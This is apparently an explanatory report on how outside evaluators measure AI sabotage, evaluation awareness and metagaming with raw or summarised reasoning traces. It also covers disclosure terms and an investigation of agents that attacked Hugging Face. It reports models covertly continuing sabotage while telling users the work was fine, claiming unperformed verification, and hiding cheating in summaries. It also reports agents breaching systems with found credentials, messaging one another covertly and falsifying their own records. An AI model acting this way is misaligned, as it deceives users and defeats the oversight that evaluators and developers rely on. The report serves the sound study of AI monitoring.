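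|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70 | 65% | About 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 8% | About 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 | 5% | 1 or 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | No cases to measure | 0 |

Mythos Preview is about twice as bad as the older models when judged by continuations alone, but at least 14 times as bad when judged by covert continuations, which only someone with the reasoning traces could identify. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model the company had trained "by essentially all available measures", but AISI's measure is evidently an exception. Most outsiders had no transcripts to check because Anthropic released the model only to selected partners.

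AISI doesn't know why the rate is so high. Mythos Preview may have a stronger tendency to hide what it does. It may also be better at acting consistently with the planted reasoning, including any plan to keep quiet. AISI could test this by planting some histories that include a plan to conceal and others that don't, and checking whether D changes.

A low D is also ambiguous, because a model has no discrepancy if it openly tells its user about the sabotage or if it continues the sabotage without writing anything about it. AISI doesn't report which was more common among the older models.

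This ambiguity is likely to matter more with newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when told to carry out certain sabotage tasks. If Astra had a lower D than Sol, it might be more honest with its users, or it might just write less down.

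### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same two kinds of test and found no confirmed sabotage in the unprompted one. In the continuation test, Sol actively continued in about 1% of runs, compared with 1% for GPT-5.5 and 2% for GPT-5.4. In 76% of these active continuations, Sol reasoned about sabotage in its trace and did not disclose this to the user.

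OpenAI's 76% is a share of all active continuations, while AISI's April figures cover only continuations where the planted history contained reasoning about sabotage, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Per 1,000 runs, Sol would covertly continue sabotage about 8 times and Mythos Preview about 46 times. Sol continued sabotage much less often than Mythos Preview, but at least as large a share of its continuations were covert.

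AISI had full reasoning only for Sol, so there is no comparable figure for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.4. Readers of the card therefore cannot tell whether 76% is worse than before, which a company deciding whether to replace one model with the next would want to know. OpenAI advises caution when using reasoning traces to compare Sol with the older models. That caution may apply even to the continuation rates if the grader used reasoning to recognise an active continuation.

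AISI also tested Sol with ControlArena, which measures whether a model can stealthily do something unwanted while completing a legitimate task. Monitors that read only the model's actions were much less reliable than those that also read its reasoning, which remained effective, "especially when they had access to raw, unsummarised reasoning traces". This suggests that AISI compared raw traces with summaries for the same model, which METR could not do with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But OpenAI gives no catch rates, so the size of these differences is unclear.

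Sol's reports also differed from its reasoning when nobody had planted any sabotage. AISI's ImpossibleMLEBench gives a model machine-learning tasks and tells it to aim for impossibly good scores. In its reasoning, Sol called some of its strategies cheating, but it often played them down or left them out when it summarised the solution for the user. OpenAI gives no rate for this either, but the test is closer to ordinary use than a continuation test because Sol did the cheating itself.

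OpenAI's monitor found a similar case in the company's internal work. Sol edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew that it hadn't. When someone challenged the claim, Sol found that the script had assigned the known target value. A careful colleague could have disproved the claim by reading the script. It is harder to tell from the script whether Sol knew the claim was false when it wrote it, and OpenAI's monitor relies on the model's reasoning to judge such cases.

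A final response can also be misleading when the trace shows no plan to deceive. In OpenAI's monitorability tests, some tasks gave Sol tools that didn't work. In the runs missed by a monitor that read only the trace, Sol recognised the failure and often planned to be transparent about it or treated it as temporary. Its final response might then present unverified work as finished. An auditor needs both the trace and the user-facing message to find these cases. AISI's measure wouldn't count them because it looks for misconduct that is evident in the trace but not in the report.

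### Three models with traces and one without

In an earlier study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5. They had full reasoning traces for the three Claude models but not for GPT-5.

They adapted Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one model plays the user and makes up the results of the tested model's commands. To make the setting more realistic, they imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, including its tools and system prompt. The tested model might have to write training data, summarise experiments or choose monitors for live traffic. The research might be meant to reduce a model's self-preservation or change its values. In some scenarios, the tested model learned that it was the model the research would change.

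AISI found no sabotage by any of the four, but the evidence behind that finding was much better for the Claude models.

| Question | Claude models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Did reviewers confirm any sabotage? | No | No |
| Did the model refuse tasks? | Often for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, much less for Opus 4.1 | Rarely, if ever |
| Did it think about refusing, then comply? | Sometimes for Opus 4.5 | Unknown |
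| Did its reasoning support its excuse for a poor choice? | Reviewers could check | Reviewers had only the visible excuse |
| Did it mention a possible test? | Rates cover reasoning and visible text | None in the visible text |
| Did its reasoning contradict its report? | AISI could have measured this | AISI could not have measured this |

The third row comes from traces in which Opus 4.5 first considered refusing, then decided it was overthinking the wider implications and should just complete the task. GPT-5 may have had similar doubts or none. Its low refusal rate measures only its behaviour, so it can't show whether GPT-5 had them.

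The fourth row matters most for sabotage. Souly and colleagues found that the runs their grader wrongly flagged mostly involved a model taking a suboptimal action and giving a reasonable justification for it. Their best guess is that the models occasionally misunderstood the scenario. With a Claude model, a reviewer could check that guess against the trace. With GPT-5, the reviewer had little evidence beyond the justification itself, and a clever saboteur would also give a reasonable one.

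Souly and colleagues recorded no mentions of testing by GPT-5, but they caution that they had no access to its traces and that it writes less text than the other models when using tools. They did not test whether GPT-5 could tell an evaluation from real use, so its absence from those results has nothing to do with missing traces. UK AISI's shorter account, *Investigating models for misalignment*, covers only the three Claude models.

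### Measuring a discrepancy with one text missing

Suppose an outside auditor can tell from the files that a model actively continued sabotage in 100 runs, and that in 80 of them it told the user the work was fine. Without the traces, the auditor knows only that D is somewhere between zero, if the model never reasoned about the sabotage in those 80 runs, and 80%, if it always did. An auditor who reported "no discrepancies found" would be presenting D as zero without having measured it.

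Summaries would help only if the summariser reliably kept all reasoning about sabotage and never added any. In the donation experiment with Claude Opus 4.8, the summaries seem to have both dropped and added material, so D calculated from summaries could be too low or too high.

A reconstruction would usually make D look close to zero. In these runs, the reconstructor starts from a report that falsely describes the work as honest, so the most natural reasoning to write for it is that of an honest assistant who made a few defensible choices. The auditor would then find that the reasoning and the report agree, because the reconstructor wrote the reasoning to fit the report. A more convincing false report would produce a closer match.

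The continuation test complicates this slightly, because the planted history contains the start of the sabotage. A reconstructor given that history might assume the sabotage continues and produce a trace that admits to it. But it would do much the same for every model, since the histories come from AISI and not from the models under test. If Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 wrote equally reassuring reports, the reconstructor would have little basis for giving one of them a D of 65% and the other 5%. In real use, it would probably lack even this clue, because the vendor would hide the earlier reasoning too.

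### How far to trust the rates

All these scenarios are simulations, and the four Claude models in the April tests could reliably distinguish them from real use when asked. Souly and colleagues also warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident it won't be caught, a possibility that the zero rate in the unprompted test doesn't rule out.

The planted histories raise a separate doubt, because the tested model did not choose to begin the sabotage. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, examines whether models can detect that someone has inserted or edited their earlier messages. If they can, and they act on it, these tests may not be valid. AISI thinks that a model which continues planted sabotage may also be more likely to start its own in situations the tests don't cover, but says the relationship is unclear. The 65% for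 Mythos Preview is therefore good evidence that the model can reason about sabotage while reporting honest work, but only weak evidence of how often it does so with real users.

AISI's April post gives percentages without run counts, but the percentages imply a minimum number of runs. If D is a plain share of runs, a value that rounds to 5% needs at least 19 cases, since one in 19 is 5.3% and one in 18 rounds to 6%. At a continuation rate of about 3%, 19 cases would take more than 500 runs. In a test of that size, Mythos Preview would have continued about 38 times, with a discrepancy in about 25 of them if all 38 qualified for the measure. The difference between 25 in 38 and one in 19 is very unlikely to be chance, but the difference between 5% and 8% could easily be, because one more case would have doubled the rate for Opus 4.6.

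By the same reasoning, Sol's 76% implies at least 17 active continuations. If 13 of 17 had discrepancies, the true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 93%, so Sol's rate may be no higher than Mythos Preview's. Other tests of rare behaviour also yield few cases. In an OpenAI test for false promises to keep working in the background, each of Sol's results is based on two to five positive cases.

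Grader errors add to this uncertainty. In the case study, human reviewers read some of the runs that the grader had flagged as sabotage and found that all the runs they read were false positives. Reviewing flagged runs removes false alarms, but it can't find sabotage that the grader missed. Souly and colleagues say the grader is hard to tune because they have no confirmed cases of sabotage to tune it on. The planted histories might help, since AISI knows they contain sabotage and could count how often a grader notices it.

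To score a discrepancy, a grader has to judge both whether the trace contains reasoning about sabotage and whether the model's report hides it. If the model recalls the earlier sabotage and rejects it, the grader could mistake that passage for a plan to continue. It could also overlook a disclosure near the end of a long report. With about 20 cases, two such mistakes in the same direction would change D by about ten percentage points.

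## Evaluation awareness in written reasoning and outside it

Suppose an auditor gives a model 50 chances to lie in simulated work, and it never does. Beforehand, the auditor saw an 80% chance that the model is honest everywhere and a 20% chance that it is honest when it recognises a test and lies otherwise. If a model of the second kind would recognise every test, it would also have a clean record, so the auditor has learned nothing and should keep the probability at 20%. If it would recognise 99% of tests, the probability should drop to 13%. If it would recognise only 90%, it would almost certainly have lied at least once, so the probability should drop to about 0.1%. The value of a clean record therefore depends on how often such a model would recognise a test, which the record doesn't show.

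The model's answer seldom shows evaluation awareness either, because the answer is about the task and a dishonest model has a reason not to mention that the task looks like a test. Souly and colleagues, who tested GPT-5 without access to its reasoning, recorded no mention of testing. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* describes tests by Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models and could read GPT-5's reasoning. In 14% of Apollo's runs, the model reasoned that someone was testing its alignment or honesty. The two sets of tests differ, so the contrast is only suggestive. *Lie to Me* (2026) provides similar evidence from 41,832 runs in which 12 open models received hints. It concluded that answers contain less than a third of the available evidence about whether a model acknowledges what influenced it.

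### The Apollo and OpenAI study of 2025

Apollo and OpenAI tried to measure the problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published in September 2025. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason from a short set of written rules against deception. They then tested the models in more than 180 simulated environments and counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

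The training could have produced this result by teaching the models not to deceive, or by teaching them to recognise a deception test and behave well in it. To find out which, Apollo read the models' raw traces, which it could access for about six months. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo explained the labelling criteria in a talk, *Can you just train models not to scheme?* A run counted as evaluation-aware only if the model clearly wrote that someone might be testing its alignment or honesty. "This might be a simulation" did not count, because o3 used that word very loosely.

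On this strict count, o3 showed awareness in about 2% of runs before the training, and both models reached about 5% after it. o3's covert actions fell by 12.6 percentage points, so runs with written awareness can account for at most 5 of those points. Hobbhahn also thought awareness very probably couldn't explain the whole improvement. But this argument applies only to awareness that the models wrote down.

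The researchers also tested whether evaluation awareness caused good behaviour by editing o3's reasoning and letting the model continue from the edited text. Covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed remarks about testing, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted some (Apollo Research, *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access*, 2026). The starting rates differ, presumably because only one set of runs already contained such remarks. Written awareness therefore reduced covert actions but did not eliminate them. An evaluator who can only read traces could not run this experiment, because it requires editing them and having the same model continue.

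Later evidence is less clear. Apollo at first reported that GPT-5 took fewer covert actions in runs where it mentioned an alignment test, but a reanalysis found that the pattern came from differences between environments. Most environments showed no significant relationship, and in one, GPT-5 took more covert actions when it mentioned a test, because it thought harder about the ethical conflict before breaking the rule. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) also cites a study of open reasoning models in which inserting or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the models' answers. Evaluators therefore have to check whether awareness improves behavior for each model and each kind of test.

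In the 2025 study, awareness in alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during a reinforcement learning run aimed only at capabilities. Hobbhahn described the model as an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a later OpenAI post by Schoen and Nitishinskaya (March 2026), identifies the run as part of o3's training, before any safety training. The run's environments did not include alignment tests, so the model wasn't simply learning to recognise those. When the researchers asked it afterwards whether transcripts came from tests or real use, it was not significantly better at telling them apart than before, so it had apparently just become more inclined to write about testing.

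### Metagaming in GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI now measures what it calls metagaming, which is broader than evaluation awareness. A model is metagaming when it reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it, beyond what the scenario says. It doesn't need to decide whether it is in a test. Following an instruction only because a monitor might catch a violation counts as metagaming, even in real use. The reasoning also counts if the model is wrong about what the grader wants.

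Schoen and Nitishinskaya adopted the broader category because the traces often did not distinguish between a test and training. One trace from the o3 run refers to "the evaluation" and "the training environment" in the same train of thought. The model also used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whoever or whatever was judging it, and did so more often as training went on. The researchers noticed this only after extensive manual review.

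OpenAI had GPT-5.4 Thinking read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning traces and flag metagaming. Metagaming was very rare in simulated deployment, where Sol continues past conversations from real use, but much more common in some tests, particularly those with impossible coding tasks. With reasoning effort matched, Sol's rate was slightly higher than GPT-5.5's. Apollo's result seems to contradict this, and Transformer reported that Sol mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5.

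| Evaluator | What counted | Tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Metagaming | Simulated deployment | Very low | No separate figure in the text |
| OpenAI | Metagaming | A suite of alignment-related tests | Slightly higher than GPT-5.5 | Slightly lower than Sol |
| Apollo | Written awareness of an alignment test | Tests for deception, scheming and sabotage | 16% | 43% (a checkpoint) |
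| UK AISI | Signs that the model knew it was in a test | Unprompted sabotage tests | 3.2% | Not reported |
| UK AISI | Signs that the model knew it was in a test | Continuation tests | 9% | Not reported |

The definitions are enough to reconcile OpenAI's comparison with Apollo's. Suppose that, in 100 runs each, GPT-5.5 wrote that someone was testing its honesty in 43 and wrote only about graders or hidden checks in another 10, while Sol did these things in 16 and 40. (Only the 43 and the 16 are real figures.) Sol's metagaming rate would be slightly higher, at 56% against 53%, but its awareness rate would be far lower, at 16% against 43%. The two measures also differed widely for GPT-5, with Apollo finding reasoning about grading in 48% of its runs and awareness of an alignment test in 14%.

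The tests also differ, and this alone can change a rate enormously. UK AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of runs. gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* reports that Apollo saw so much written awareness in the same model that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Apollo then declined to give a formal assessment. Apollo compared Sol with a checkpoint of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI doesn't state in its card whether the two models reasoned at the same effort. The entry on Sol in Apollo Research's *Scheming research* has no awareness figures, so the 16% and 43% come from OpenAI's account of Apollo's work.

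Accurate reports of evaluation awareness can also give very different rates, depending on how clear a sign the grader requires. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) scored 3,000 outputs from each of six open models on MASK, a set of prompts that test honesty. For Olmo3-32B, 6.1% of outputs contained some sign of awareness, but only 0.13% (four outputs) contained more than a weak or ambiguous remark.

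The kind of test a model suspects may matter more than whether it suspects one. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with the request 24 to 46 percentage points more often in traces where it thought the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than in traces where it thought the user was testing its boundaries. Models also guess wrong. In one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, Sol was completely mistaken about the purpose in about 70% of samples. An evaluator needs the wording of the model's remark about the test to interpret the result, because a model that mistakes a safety test for a coding exam may comply for that reason alone.

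### What a falling rate can mean

The rate that evaluators report is a product of two others:

V = A × s

Apollo could read evaluation awareness in 43% of GPT-5.5's runs and 16% of Sol's. A model can recognise a test without writing that down, so the true rate could be anything from 43% to 100% for GPT-5.5 and from 16% to 100% for Sol. If both models wrote down their awareness equally often, Sol recognised tests much less often. If both recognised 60% of the tests, the share of those runs in which they wrote it down fell from 72% for GPT-5.5 to 27% for Sol. Apollo's two figures can't show which explanation is right, and OpenAI gives the same warning in its card. In its own evaluation of Sol, METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment", which makes it hard to believe that the model had simply stopped noticing tests.

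In at least one case, silence seems to explain a fall in mentions better than reduced awareness does. Donnelly and colleagues report that when UK AISI asked two Claude models after an interaction whether it had been a test, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5% of the time. The rate of spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between the two versions. If we treat the answers to the question as a rough estimate of A, then s fell from 88% to 5%. The estimate is rough because a model may recognise a test only when asked. But an auditor who saw only the fall in mentions would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the model's ability to recognise tests.

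Schoen and Nitishinskaya found the same ambiguity within a single model. In one environment, o3 had to record measurements that exceeded a limit and was under pressure to falsify them. Between the end of its capabilities training and its release, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to be honest for its own sake, or it may have kept reasoning about the grader without writing it down. They said they were still working on a way to tell which. In another environment, where a high score would block the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, so safety training does not always reduce it in the written reasoning.

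If developers published thorough tests of faithfulness, outsiders could get some idea of how much of its reasoning a model leaves unwritten. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of these tests.

### Apollo's argument for white-box access

In May 2026, Apollo argued that evaluators need access to a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Raw traces let evaluators find and count written evaluation awareness, and editing those traces lets them check whether that awareness changes behaviour, but neither method detects awareness that the model never writes down. Apollo also wants developers to let evaluators steer the model, which means altering its activations so that it treats a test as real use. If a developer uses steering in its own safety tests, Apollo thinks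 outside evaluators should be able to do something equivalent. It expects that developers could protect their secrets by having evaluators work in isolated environments.

Apollo's main example is Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview. By reading activations, Anthropic found evaluation awareness that the model hadn't written down in 6.5% of cases, compared with 0.8% in which the model wrote it down. If the two groups don't overlap, someone with only the raw traces would have found about one in nine of the aware cases. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to awareness in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, some forms of misaligned behaviour became more common, which reading traces alone could not have shown.

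Apollo goes too far when it writes that evaluators without internal access must assume awareness is always present and materially affects every result. Its own reanalysis of GPT-5 found no consistent link between awareness and covert actions, and the o3 run kept misbehaving at a high rate in several environments while it reasoned about its graders. Evaluators can also use partial methods that need no internal access. In its GPT-5 report, Apollo proposed comparing a model's behaviour across versions of a scenario that look more or less like a test. As an evaluator, Apollo would be among those receiving the access it asks for, although this doesn't make its argument wrong.

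The tools are a bigger difficulty, because researchers can't know whether a probe detects unwritten awareness without cases in which they already know that the model was aware. Donnelly and colleagues created such cases by training an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on 164,470 invented documents about a fictional family of models that add the sign § to their answers whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training removed most talk of evaluation from the model's reasoning but kept the sign in its answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the trained model added the sign 99.7% of the time, but only 0.1% of the time when researchers told it in its instructions that it was not in an evaluation.

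The researchers then tried to use the model's activations to predict the sign before it appeared. They measured the predictions by AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Even the best reading of each kind did poorly across four sets of prompts.

| Method | How it works | Median AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Looks for a direction in the activations that separates aware from unaware cases | 0.66 |
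| Jacobian Lens | Translates activations into the words they make likely | 0.72 |
| Activation Oracle | Has a trained copy of the model answer a question about the activations | 0.63 |

This casts doubt on figures such as the 6.5% for Mythos Preview, because outsiders can't check them independently, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Anthropic used different methods on a different model, and the trained Qwen model is an imperfect stand-in because it responds to questions that look like exams but hardly to cues that a harmful request is a test. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it added the sign only 5% of the time, although it did so 94.3% of the time when its instructions called the interaction an evaluation. Apollo is concerned about models that recognise alignment tests, which the Qwen model mostly didn't do.

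Steering has also produced uneven results. When Schoen and Nitishinskaya steered o3's activations towards "evaluation" or "deployment", the model sometimes behaved better and sometimes worse. In some tests, steering in either direction removed the misaligned actions. They took this to mean that the model doesn't organise its thinking around that distinction. An evaluator who steered such a model towards "deployment" and saw no misbehaviour would not know whether the steering had worked.

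Activations would therefore give evaluators something to investigate, but they can't yet be used to reliably detect evaluation awareness that a model doesn't write down. For now, raw traces are more useful when the model does write it down, and researchers also need them to develop the other detection tools. OpenAI is using written metagaming to check new detection methods while models still express it clearly enough to study.

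### Remarks about testing in summaries and reconstructions

A summariser can easily drop a remark about testing. In the date run, "these dates look like a benchmark, so I had better follow the instructions to the letter" is only 16 words long, which would be about 0.3% of a trace of average length for DeepSeek-R1. The remark also does not help repair the date function, so a summary of the repair would be complete without it.

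Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how often summaries keep such remarks. The nearest evidence is the donation experiment with Claude Opus 4.8, where clear awareness was about half as common in the summaries as in the raw traces. The summaries were less than half as long as the traces, so this summariser doesn't seem to have singled out the remarks for removal. But the user's offer to donate was an obvious attempt to sway the model, so remarks about it may have appeared more than once in a trace.

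Summaries can misrepresent trends in evaluation awareness because they are more likely to include a remark that the model repeats. Suppose a summariser keeps each remark with a probability of 25%, independently of the others. If an older model mentions the test five times in every run, 76% of its summaries will contain at least one mention. If its successor mentions the test once in every run, the figure will be 25%. The raw traces would show awareness in every run of both models, while the summaries would suggest that it had dropped by two thirds. A vendor that changed its summariser between models could create a similar drop when the models' reasoning had not changed, or hide a real one.

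Summaries can also lose the wording that makes a remark informative. A summariser might turn "the watchers may check this" into a note that the model considered the requirements, or leave it out as noise. Even an accurate note that the model "considered whether this was a test" leaves out which kind of test it suspected. OpenAI's metagaming monitor scores reasoning from 0 to 100 on how far it seems to undermine a test's validity, and a note like that would give the monitor little evidence for a score.

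A reconstruction can't restore a remark that the summary left out, since a passing thought about testing seldom changes anything else in the visible record. A reconstructor can only judge whether the prompt looks like a test. That could help test designers find out whether another model considers a scenario contrived. But if Sol and GPT-5.5 gave similar answers to the same prompts, their reconstructions would show similar rates of awareness, whether the true rates were 16% and 43% or the reverse.

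The editing experiment is also impossible with a reconstruction. Deleting "this looks like a test" from invented reasoning can't show how the original model would have behaved without that thought, because nobody knows whether it had the thought. An outsider can still ask the model after a run whether the run was a test, as UK AISI did with the two Claude models. The reply gives some indication of how well the model can recognise tests, but it doesn't establish that the model recognised this one while working.

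## Which outside evaluators have had raw traces, and on what terms

OpenAI hides GPT-5's raw chain of thought from customers, but a few outside evaluators have read it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that several organisations testing the model had direct access, so that they could look for sandbagging or scheming that "might only be discernible through reading the chain-of-thought".

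These are the main documented cases:

| Evaluator | Models | Date | Reasoning seen | Known conditions and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 | 2025 | Reasoning traces | About six months of access for o3 and o4-mini |
| METR | GPT-5 | 2025 to January 2026 | Raw traces for some runs | In the monitor comparison, public tasks only, read only by OpenAI models |
| METR | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | Reasoning traces in 81 runs | Confidentiality agreement; OpenAI approved the report |
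| METR | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2026 | Summaries | No raw traces |
| METR | Internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | February to March 2026 | Raw traces | Each company approved the non-public evidence |
| METR | GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | Raw traces through an API | Confidentiality agreement; OpenAI approved the post |
| METR, with Redwood Research | An internal OpenAI model and GPT-5.6 Sol | July to August 2026 | Raw traces in about 1,300 transcripts | Work on OpenAI's premises; OpenAI could redact |
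| UK AISI | Several Claude models, from Opus 4.1 to Mythos 5 | Studies published in 2026 | Full traces | Opus 4.7 often wrote no reasoning about its cheating |
| UK AISI | GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | Studies published in 2026 | None for GPT-5, incomplete for the others | No comparison with Claude's reasoning |
| UK AISI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | Raw traces | No earlier OpenAI model to compare it with |

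METR had raw traces from GPT-5 and AISI had them from Claude Sonnet 4.5, but each had raw traces from only one of these two models, so neither could compare them on equal terms. Without Claude's raw traces, METR could not find out whether summaries had weakened its monitors.

Evaluators may also have little time to read what they receive. AISI and Apollo had less than a week to evaluate Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

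### Two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR published a timeline of its access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. It received an early version on 4 November 2025 and, the next day, a connection that showed the model's reasoning. It received a newer version on 7 November. On 11 November, OpenAI told METR to treat the newer version as final. The next day, OpenAI said that a bug might have affected that version and that METR should ideally repeat its evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

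The connection that showed the reasoning also stored METR's data, as it had in the monitor comparison with GPT-5. METR read traces from 81 runs: 31 of research engineering tasks, 20 of tests about subverting an overseer's strategy, and 30 of invented scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone, leak information or let a person die. METR said it hoped to read traces across all its main evaluations in future.

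A monitor based on GPT-5 searched 51 of these traces for signs of sandbagging and flagged seven, all false alarms. The same monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples. If it did equally well here, and the model reasoned about sandbagging in 7% of such runs, METR would still have had about a one in twenty chance of finding no case. METR drew no confident conclusion from such a small sample.

METR also relied on OpenAI's statement that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its traces. METR couldn't check this and assumed it was true. Even an evaluator with every raw trace would need this assurance, since such training can keep a model's bad intentions out of the traces.

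### Four developers in one exercise

METR had its broadest access in a pilot that ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that it received non-public information, such as how the companies used these models internally. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have launched a small "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without any human knowing, and plausibly had a motive to do so.

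METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), says it advised on negotiating the agreements. METR wrote a private report for each company, which could then approve what non-public evidence METR published, according to a copy of METR's announcement in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. The published report states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. This helps readers, who can't otherwise tell a harmless redaction from a damaging one, but they still have to trust METR's judgment of what was important.

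METR's *Featured Research* says the organisation takes no payment for its risk assessments, although developers supply model access and tokens. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results.

### The terms for GPT-5.6 Sol

To evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received API access to the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), and the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide for its Codex software and updated answers to METR's questionnaire about risk. METR worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post.

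OpenAI and METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the post for confidential information but not judge METR's conclusions about safety. METR says it changed no conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review. It was free to publish any part of the evaluation that depended only on information that is now public, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

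This restriction matters most for raw traces. Customers can now use Sol, so anyone can repeat a test of its behavior. Its raw reasoning is still hidden, so OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that only the reasoning can support. There is no sign that it did, and METR published unflattering findings about the model, including its high rate of cheating. But if METR had found more and OpenAI had refused permission to publish it, readers would have no way to know.

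OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors, and they appear to give it more control over publication than METR's informal understanding does. One excerpt requires the assessor to get written approval for any research publication and sets no limit on the grounds for refusal. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, whereas METR's understanding covers only confidentiality. In a review for accuracy, a developer could reject a claim such as "the model meant to mislead its user" because it reads the same trace more charitably. METR's own contract may differ from the excerpts, which OpenAI describes as illustrative.

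The excerpts treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, along with the assessor's own work and the terms of the agreement. In one, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. A developer that hides its model's reasoning from competitors could well argue that raw traces are trade secrets.

METR attached nearly the same disclaimer to its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, seven months before the Sol evaluation. METR praised the arrangement as "an excellent step forward" in both reports, and OpenAI kept the right to approve their publication.

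### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, about 700 of the agents OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents used credentials they had found, entered the company's systems and obtained private data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the conclusions of two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

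About 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately found a way to leave each other messages, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release as a product, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

On 29 July, OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, including how the agents had reasoned. The investigators first got about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they sampled messages from the board, 15 were about the attack, and they could match only three of those to a transcript they had. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

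METR was willing to publish with that limitation stated, but OpenAI invited the team back and supplied a more complete set. It contained 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple text search for the agents' message board. METR already had some of them, so the total came to about 1,300, all with raw chains of thought. OpenAI attested that they were unredacted, and METR noticed no evidence to the contrary. The investigators then took 100 random messages and traced 93 to the exact action that produced them. They believe agents in the set were responsible for another six.

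The fuller set and the extra time changed the findings. The investigators didn't learn until their third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own action records. A selected sample of raw traces can therefore mislead an evaluator even if the traces are unaltered. The sample was probably chosen in good faith, since OpenAI later replaced it, but the investigators could measure what was missing only because they also had a copy of the message board.

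Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so the investigators couldn't read them all. They delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. The passages people saw were therefore selected by a model that was involved in the attack and made by the company under investigation.

METR reported that its analysis agents made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One mentioned that an agent had given a malicious change a harmless-looking description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no lies by its analysis agents, but it isn't confident that it would have caught them. An evaluator with raw traces still needs a trustworthy way to read them, which becomes harder as access becomes more complete.

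### Answers or the scorer

METR concluded that the agents in the attack seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scorer worked. Early accounts had described the attack as theft of answers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, summarising OpenAI's disclosure, said the agents had broken in "to steal solutions for a cybersecurity benchmark".

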